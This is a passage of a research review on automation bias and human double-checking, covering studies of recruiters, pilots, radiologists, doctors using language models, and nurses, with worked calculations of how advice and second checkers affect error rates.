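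Dell’Acqua explains the result with a model in which the AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The parameter a measures how precise the score is. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

When a is 1, the score is useless and P is always one half. As a grows, most scores push P close to 0 or 1. The recruiter can follow the AI without effort, or make an effort that always yields the right answer. C is the size of that effort as a fraction of the value of a right decision. She makes the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C, because only then is her chance of being wrong if she follows the AI greater than C. The table shows what the model implies when C is one tenth.

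| AI alone is right | Cases in which the recruiter just follows it | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 1) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% (a = 2) | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 59% | 1.6% |
| 97% (a = 5) | 90% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Going from the 75% AI to the 87.5% AI raises the number of wrong decisions by more than half, because the recruiter leaves many more cases unchecked. She is still better off, since she makes about half as much effort, but an employer who cares about the errors and not her effort is worse off. The pattern can reverse if effort is more burdensome to her. If C is 0.3, for example, the better AI leads to fewer wrong decisions. The model therefore shows that a better aid can do harm, not that it usually will.

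Decisions made with the worthless AI are perfect in the table only because effort always succeeds in the model, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. In the experiment, the recruiters without AI were the least accurate. They also worked less hard than those with the 75% AI, although the model predicts that people work hardest when they have no useful advice. Perhaps an aid that people know to be unreliable not only avoids making them complacent but also gives them something to test their own judgement against.

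Experienced recruiters account for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. They were more inclined to use their own judgment, which helped when the advice was often wrong. With the 85% AI and the perfect AI, they did worse than less experienced recruiters. Every override of perfect advice is an error, so they relied on the perfect AI too little. Recruiters with the better AI followed its recommendations more often than others followed the 75% AI, but even those with the perfect AI sometimes overrode it. A popular summary of *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, quoted by Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, oversimplifies this by describing recruiters with the better AI as following it blindly.

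### When the software is confident

An aid's confidence varies from case to case, which its average accuracy doesn't show. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Such a prediction is less likely to be wrong if the AI is well calibrated, so under the checking rule a check is worth less, and reducing effort may be sensible.

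The participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, even though they put in less effort. A person can skim a claim, form a quick opinion and then trust that opinion over the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues traced the underweighting mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information, and less to doubts about the AI. Lower effort is therefore a poor sign of how much someone trusts a machine. Urging these people to be more sceptical of the AI might make their decisions worse, since they already discount it too heavily.

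Agarwal and colleagues measured how accurate people were with the AI's help and how that accuracy varied with the AI's prediction. These measurements already include the effects of any lost effort or mistaken beliefs, so the method did not require a full theory of what people were thinking. The researchers successfully used them to predict how other ways of dividing the work would perform. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added a negligible benefit. These results come from one fact-checking task, and an organisation can use the arrangement only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to when it is right.

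Several theoretical papers now examine how an employer could pay people to stay attentive. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that human vigilance can become harder to reward as AI becomes more reliable. It adds that workers adjust their effort to how capable they believe the AI is, and they may be wrong. A worker who overestimates an improvement in the AI may cut back by more than the improvement justifies, and the combined result may get no better.

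Vigilance is more expensive when a system is more reliable, because a worker must check more cases to catch each error. Suppose an employer pays a worker only for each error she catches, each check takes 3 minutes, and checking catches 90% of errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, she must check about 22 cases to catch one error, so the reward has to cover about 67 minutes of work. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, she must check about 1,100, and the reward has to cover about 56 hours.

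## How a computer's advice changes the judgement

A reward for catching errors can get a worker to check, but she still has to interpret what she finds. A radiologist who misses a tumour that her software left unmarked may have overlooked it, or she may have seen it and dismissed it. Looking longer would help only if she had overlooked it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows an aid's advice, or does nothing because the aid is silent, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The paper argues that the weak form resembles complacency and can amount to negligence, while the strong form means treating the machine's judgement as more authoritative than one's own.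 One case it cites comes close to the strong form. During the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still acted on its threat classification.

Neither label fits an operator who had too much work to be reasonably expected to find the contradictory evidence, or someone who follows a machine to protect themselves. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour reliably, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

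### The 1999 flight experiment

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) then compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but that the other instruments were always right.

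Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on the research, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students obeyed it 65% of the time, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all 6 wrong instructions.

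The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The aided students got about 83 of the 88 ordinary events right, compared with 72 for the others. On the 12 events where the aid failed, they got fewer than 6 right, while the others got nearly all of them. If students kept treating the aid the same way, these averages imply that it would lower their total score only if it failed on more than about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, which would be a poor assumption in an aircraft, where one missed warning can matter more than many routine responses.

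On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The experiment did not record where the students looked, so it cannot distinguish those who never checked the gauges from those who saw the correct reading and followed the aid's advice anyway.

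### Overlooking evidence and overruling it

To separate the two, a researcher has to know what the person had seen or concluded before following the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. Students made the commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

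Their example of the strong form is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

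One objection is that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate may reasonably defer to a machine that is usually right, and Rosbach and colleagues did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the machine's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy. He knows that the AI's training data contain too few people with such incomes, yet he accepts its high-risk label because its advice has generally been good. He is biased because he has a specific reason to doubt the machine in this case.

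The reply is sound as a definition, but the pathology results do not show that the experts trusted the AI too much. Chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29 if changing their minds made no difference on average. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues gives clearer evidence. Participants in a trust game first judged, from a partner's record, whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% cooperated, but 44% did when an AI advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect, so the participants were not simply deferring to any advice.

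### Missing and misplaced marks on mammograms

The British mammography trial described earlier had 50 readers and 180 cases, but the software missed too few cancers to show how its failures affected readers. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a follow-up study designed to show this, using 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers, on which the software had done badly. It had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers later judged the same cases without them. The table shows how often each group decided correctly.

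| Type of case | With the software's marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The differences were statistically significant for the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers, but not for the correctly marked ones. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Leaving them out raised the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with the software and 54% without, so the gap remained.

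Readers who could see that the software had left an image unmarked missed more cancers but also correctly cleared more healthy women, which suggests that they had raised their decision threshold. Under the signal detection formula given earlier, raising the threshold enough to lift specificity from 88% to 94% would by itself lower sensitivity from 46% to about 32%. The further fall to 21% would reflect a poorer ability to tell cancers from healthy cases. This rough calculation from pooled percentages suggests that more than half of the lost sensitivity came from readers treating the lack of a mark as evidence of health.

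They had some reason to do so. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the software had left only one or two cancers unmarked, along with 6 to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers that the software would do worse, and some did not notice. Of the 10 who completed a questionnaire afterwards, 4 thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and 5 found its marks more useful.

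Alberdi and colleagues added the group without marks only after seeing how badly the first 20 readers had done, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. They proposed two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers might have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or found a suspicious area and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to study what readers do when a newer AI is wrong. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The researchers had chosen a set in which the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with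 it. Their eyes came to rest on these images almost as often with AI (0.44 times a second) as without it (0.47).

Such a small change in how the readers looked at the images seems unlikely to explain why they missed more than twice as many of these cancers. The finding fits better with the strong form, in which they saw much the same evidence but judged it differently. However, a rate for the whole image does not show how long they looked at the tumour itself.

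The readers also cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, with specificity rising from 21% to 39%. It would have fallen if they had simply followed the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers flagged without AI. The AI marked her images in three places, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then flagged her. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or they may have flagged fewer women in general the second time. Because everyone read without AI first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again.

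The way an aid shifts attention can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI, half of them from women with cancer. They were more accurate on average with AI. They also spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Looking less at the rest of the breast does no harm if the tumour is in the flagged area, but it makes a tumour elsewhere easier to miss.

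### How help and harm can cancel out

If an aid helps on some cases and harms on others, its average effect can be close to zero. In the British trial, the software did not significantly change readers' average sensitivity or specificity, yet about 28% of their decisions differed between the readings with and without it. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since experts often change their minds when they see a case again.

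Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for a pattern in the changes. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without software. They measured each reader's ability, also without software, as

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls patients at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The researchers then estimated how the software changed the chance of a correct recall for every combination of difficulty and ability.

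The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. When they used it, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the 6 most able readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. Without the software, these six had found about 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so the drop was larger than their original lead.

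The large loss hardly affected the average because it came from so few readings. A gain of 1.6 points over nearly 2,000 readings means about 32 more cancers recalled, while a loss of 14.5 points over about 90 readings means 13 fewer. A hospital whose readers were all as good as the top six might therefore recall fewer cancers with software that had looked harmless in the trial.

However, Povyakalo and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the software seemed to help or harm. Readers who did best without software had also probably been somewhat lucky and would tend to do worse on another reading with or without it, so luck may explain part of the result. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain much, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. A new trial that fixed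 the groups in advance would be a better test.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In an experiment reported by Imaging Technology News (2023), Dratsch and colleagues used a fictitious AI so that they could plan its errors, which researchers can't do with a real aid. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and the supposed AI suggested a rating for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

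Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, and in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, but even the experts got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no group working without advice, so the radiologists might have made some of these errors anyway. Experience does not always protect people. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

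A later experiment by Pesapane and colleagues also tested how AI advice affected radiologists who had already reached their own conclusion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when deliberately wrong advice came first, radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), with rates of 41.7% among the least experienced and 30.0% among the most experienced. When the advice came after their own reading, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), which is direct evidence that advice can change a judgement a person has already made.

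Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which may make a wrong answer harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the other group's six.

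Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, their scores on the other three differed by about 28 points on average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger.

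The trial shows that even doctors who have taken a course on AI do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. It does not show whether they would have done better with no advice, because both groups had access to the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 successor with 72 doctors and a newer model, has the same limitation. It also put errors into three of six recommendations, but it tested a way of making doctors more careful.

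### Ignoring good advice

Other experiments have found that people make too little use of an aid. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. Doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so doctors could have gained a good deal from it but didn't. Disregarding good advice may be only part of the reason, because the doctors wrote their own instructions for the model and may have got poorer answers than the researchers, who wrote the instructions when it worked alone.

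Before the fact-checking experiment described in the previous section, Agarwal and Moehring worked with Rajpurkar and Salz on a study of professional radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not always improve their decisions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray. A misleading shadow can fool both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions would be.

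People may also reject a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on this "algorithm aversion", in which people avoided or overrode a computer even though it did better than human judges.

A person can give advice too little weight and still be misled by it. Suppose the radiologist's own reading and the software's verdict are independent, and the software is right 90% of the time. To combine them correctly, she should multiply her odds of a tumour by 9 if the software labels the image a tumour, and divide them by 9 if it labels the image harmless. Suppose she underrates the software and uses 3 instead of 9, and flags an image when she thinks a tumour is more likely than not.

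On one image she thinks a tumour is 70% likely, which is odds of 7 to 3, and the software classifies it as harmless. She divides the odds by 3, which lowers her estimate to 44%, so she passes the image. She should have divided by 9, which would have given 21% and the same decision. If there is a tumour, an experimenter will record a case of automation bias, even though she gave the advice too little weight. On another image she thinks a tumour is 80% likely, and the software again classifies it as harmless. Dividing the odds by 3 lowers her estimate to 57%, so she flags the image. Dividing by 9 would have given the correct estimate of 31%, and she would have passed it. If the patient is healthy, the experimenter will record that she ignored good advice.

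A study therefore needs cases where the advice is right, cases where it is wrong, and a measure of how well people judge without it. The table shows invented results for four radiologists judging 100 images with software that is right on 90. Each radiologist would be right on 80 without the software, and their errors are independent of the software's.

| What she does when the software disagrees with her | Correct when the software is right | Correct when the software is wrong | Correct overall |
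|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| Follows it half the time | 81 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 85 |
| Always follows it | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| Follows it mostly when it is right | 87 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 93 |

In an experiment that used only wrong advice, the radiologist who ignores the software would score best of the four, although she has the lowest overall score. If all the advice were right, the one who always follows it would score best. The last radiologist is the best of the four because she can often tell when the software is wrong, but only the overall score shows this. That score depends on how often the advice is wrong. If it were wrong half the time, as it was for the doctors given flawed recommendations in the Pakistani trial, always following it would be far worse than ignoring it.

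### What reviews have found

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Most of the studies found that people did better overall with decision support. Their pooled analysis of clinical systems found that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%. If doctors would get 20% of cases wrong without advice, they would get about 25% of the same cases wrong with wrong advice.

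The mammography experiments showed larger effects. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, readers missed about 61% of the 20 cancers that the software marked wrongly or not at all, compared with 43% without the software, a relative increase of 43%. In the eye-tracking experiment, misses on the cancers that the AI overlooked more than doubled. Both experiments used cases chosen because the machine had failed on them. Many of these cancers may also have been hard for people to judge, so advice could sway them more easily.

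A more recent review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), covered 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. It concluded that automation bias depends on the person's professional expertise, their knowledge of AI and how hard the answer is to verify, as well as on excessive trust and limited attention. The finding about expertise fits the experiments with radiologists, in which the least experienced were the most easily misled.

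Neither review can establish whether people, on balance, rely on machines too much, because both were designed to study over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues note that research attributing automation bias to excessive trust almost never mentions the opposite tendency.

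## What happens when two people check the same work

A wrong suggestion from a computer can mislead even an expert, and the traditional safeguard is to have a second person check the same work. How much the second person helps depends partly on whether both people tend to miss the same cases, and partly on how hard each one works knowing the other is checking too.

### Why a colleague changes how hard people work

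In the classic experiments on social loafing, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. The effect also appears in mental work. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as people working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

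In a 1993 review of research on shared work, the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams argued that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to achieve something they value. A radiologist whose colleague checks the same images has reason to expect less from her effort. If the hospital records only their joint result, nobody will credit her with a tumour she finds or blame her for one she misses. Her colleague may also find the same tumours without her, especially if he is skilled.

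The same reasoning can make her work harder. If her colleague will see her marks, a careless reading could embarrass her. If she knows he is careless, she may try to make up for him, which psychologists call social compensation. The presence of other people can also affect her work directly. Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that it strengthens whatever response comes most readily, which helps on simple, well-practised tasks and can hurt on unfamiliar ones. A real double check involves several of these influences at once, so only measurement can show which is strongest.

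### Two people watching the same machine

Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether two people would avoid the errors that one person makes with an automated aid. The experiment used the same simulated flights as the 1999 study, with 48 students flying alone and 96 flying in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and solved two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

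According to Skitka's report to NASA, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, and obeyed 3.25 of its 6 wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, the pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the 6. With 48 crews of each size, a gain that large should have been visible.

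Loafing is only one possible explanation, because the experimenters did not record who looked at what. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, and because they had no buttons of their own, they had to get the pilot to act on any problem they noticed.

Dietrich Manzey's group at Technische Universität Berlin directly measured how operators check an automated system. In their simulated chemical plant, the system reports the state of a reaction chamber and the planned action, such as lowering the temperature. The operator can check the report by clicking to reveal two instrument readings, and the computer records every click. Meanwhile, the operator has to calculate orders for chemicals and exchange the coolant in two vessels.

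Two early studies, from 2007 and 2013, found that people checked less when they believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system. However, people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair had little room to do better. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, therefore compared pairs directly with individuals. Each of their 36 participants saw 144 automated decisions, all correct, over about 48 minutes. The experimenters told the pairs that only the team's performance would count, and that an error caught by either partner would count for both.

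On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the decisions, and people in pairs checked 85 each. Pairs together checked 125, counting each decision that at least one member checked. This was not significantly more than people working alone checked, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that the second person had not made the system more reliable.

The averages support a milder conclusion, that the pairs achieved about half of the possible gain. Two people who each checked 112 decisions, chosen independently, would together have covered about 137, and the pairs covered 125. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. The change over time is a bigger worry, because the pairs were clearly ahead only for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more, and people in pairs slightly less. Real control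 room shifts last much longer than the experiment's 48 minutes.

Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People in pairs who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Even with that much loafing, a pair whose misses are independent should find more failures than a lone person, unless the lone person finds more than about 89% of them. So either the failures were easy for someone working alone to find, or the partners tended to miss the same ones.

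Other pairs in those experiments expected feedback on their individual performance. Their members checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Both kinds of pair duplicated work in the same way, so shared credit seems to have caused the loss.

### A second check that comes later

Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. The second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

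A colleague's visible performance seems to matter more than the colleague's reputation. In a simulated inspection of copper components for cracks and pores, researchers told some second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced. They found as many flaws as inspectors who were told nothing about him, possibly because both groups could see that he had found only 66% of the flaws.

In 2022 Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and unblinded checks in a chemical quality-control task, which participants did alongside two other tasks. In the blinded version, neither the first nor the second checker worked less than people checking alone. In the unblinded version, second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable first checker and checked considerably less themselves. They did not put the saved effort into the other two tasks, so they were not just prioritizing work that needed them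 more. In both versions, pairs still found more defects than individuals.

### Searching for a letter in noise

Cymek's 2024 study, cited earlier for its figures on redundant checkers, tested whether the same thing happens when people have only one task. Participants searched simulated mammograms, made of visual noise, for a letter E. The harmless lookalike was a letter F. The images were blurred, and participants sharpened one small area at a time with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained a target, and there were 36 targets in all. A coloured frame warned participants who spent more than about nine seconds on an image, but they could keep searching.

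Participants in the team groups logged in together and saw an icon flash when folders supposedly passed between them, but their computers were not connected. Cymek later paired the results of first and second inspectors.

In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Participants showed no sign of loafing. First inspectors, second inspectors and people working alone spent similar amounts of time on each image and examined a similar share of it, between 87% and 90%. Pairs found 70.9% of the targets and individuals 39.8%. Pairs also made more false alarms over the whole session, 3.0 compared with 1.6 for individuals.

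Two independent people who each find 39.8% of the targets should together find 63.7%. (Cymek gives 64.93%, which does not follow from her own formula.) The pairs did better because first inspectors found about 50% and second inspectors about 46%, slightly more than people working alone. Two independent people with those rates would find 72.6%, a little more than the pairs found. Knowing about a partner may have raised effort slightly, but the individual differences were not statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so it also does not rule out a small amount of loafing.

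In the second experiment, with 57 participants, a script marked the images, but second inspectors thought their partner had made the marks. For the first three quarters of the session, the script marked every target and nothing else. In the last quarter it marked nothing, as if a good colleague had become tired or distracted, and left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

| Average result | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
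|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Image area examined | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so they did not loaf by the usual definition. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors were slower than people working alone, though that difference just missed statistical significance. First inspectors expected their partner to see their marks, which gave them a reason to be careful.

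The second inspectors seem to have known that they were holding back. When asked whether they had put in as much effort as they would have alone, they gave an average of 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.1 for first inspectors. This difference also fell just short of significance. If the difference is real, such loafing is a choice rather than something people do without noticing, which would make it easier to influence.

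In the last quarter of the session, pairs found 67% of the targets, while participants working alone found 36%. Cymek compares the pairs' result with the 62.8% expected from two independent people, but that figure uses the solo participants' average over the whole session. Their last-quarter results alone give an expected 58.6%.

The combined score is somewhat artificial. The second inspectors had spent most of the session behind a partner who never made a mistake, but the score used the finds of real first inspectors, who caught fewer than half the targets. A second inspector working behind one of them would soon have noticed the misses and might have worked harder. The score could also be too high, because the sudden lack of marks may have alerted second inspectors to the problem. The area they examined held steady or rose slightly in the last quarter, while it fell for everyone else.

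The clearest effect was on false alarms. Second inspectors made about a quarter as many as people working alone, and roughly a ninth as many as first inspectors. They appear to have raised their decision threshold, which makes sense when the first inspector is good. If 6 of 1,000 images show a tumour and the first radiologist finds 90% of them, she misses 0.6 on average. An image she left unmarked is then about ten times less likely to show a tumour than an unread image, so the second radiologist should want stronger evidence before flagging it.

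People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. This makes it harder for a second reader to check scans for tumours if they can see the first reader's marks, because they know that nearly everything still unmarked is harmless. A second reader who can't see the marks still has all the tumours to find.

Cymek suggests that workload explains why second inspectors cut their effort so much in the 2022 study and so little in this one. A person with three tasks has more to gain from leaving one of them to a partner. The two studies also differed in other ways. For example, the marks in this study showed exactly where the target was, whereas the earlier alert indicated only that a product was faulty. An experiment that varied only the number of tasks could show whether workload explains the difference.

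### A robot as the first inspector

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with an industrial robot arm. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, again by sharpening one small area at a time. To help convince them that it was inspecting the boards, the robot moved from board to board in the same room with a camera in its gripper. The experimenters had actually prepared its marks in advance. These showed every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed 5 of 24 in the last quarter.

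Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those 5 defects on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent the same time on each board, examined almost all of it, and gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues think that students with the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed. Similarly, some participants in the fault-diagnosis experiments described earlier opened the right readings but did not take them in.

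This form of loafing would trouble any organisation that monitors its checkers, because it would not show up in the time they spent or the area they covered. But the evidence for it is weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a robot could not make people more careful. Each student had also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one on working with robots and one on visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start.

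The result also doesn't show that the students treated the robot as a teammate. Nobody in the experiment followed a human first inspector, or saw the same marks without a robot as their source. Students working alone had to find all 24 defects in the last quarter themselves, which gave them steady practice. Those with the robot had found no defects on their own in the first three quarters of the session, because the robot had missed none. They might have missed more defects later just from lack of practice, or because they assumed an unmarked board was sound, which would be ordinary automation bias.

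### Double-checking medication

Participants in laboratory studies do the checks they are asked to do, at least at first, but a nurse on a hospital ward may have trouble finding a second nurse. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain high-risk medicines. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that nurses carried out the required check for between about half and nearly all doses, depending on the setting.

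Nurses often skipped the check for practical reasons, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms. In one interview study, nurses said they deliberately skipped it when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. This resembles the rule for when checking is worth the trouble, except that the nurses estimated the chance of an error from their confidence that they hadn't made one.

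Even a completed double check may cover few of the required items. In a simulation of giving opioids, described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff carried out a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. They verified the dose most often, but fewer than half of them did so.

A second person can also complete a check without doing it independently. Suppose a child needs 120 mg of a drug that comes at 40 mg per millilitre. The correct volume is 3 ml, but the first nurse draws up 4 ml. A second nurse who calculates the volume herself will get 3 ml and notice the discrepancy. If the first nurse holds out the syringe and says "four millilitres, all right?", the second may confirm only that it contains 4 ml. Zhao and colleagues call this a primed check, the hospital equivalent of an unblinded inspection. The chart will show the same two signatures for a primed check as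 for an independent one.

Rank makes the problem worse, because a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. In interviews that Cymek cites, health workers describe the same deference to authority and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when someone else will check. These accounts fit the laboratory findings on shared credit and reliable partners, but they are self-reports rather than measurements of effort.

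Double checks are popular, but it is not entirely clear that they prevent errors or harm. A classic study, summarised in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer errors, or one error avoided for about every 1,160 medications that a second nurse checked. A second person who independently caught 70% of errors would have cut the rate to about 0.9 per 1,000. Some of the shortfall may come from errors that no check before the dose could catch, such as a forgotten dose. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

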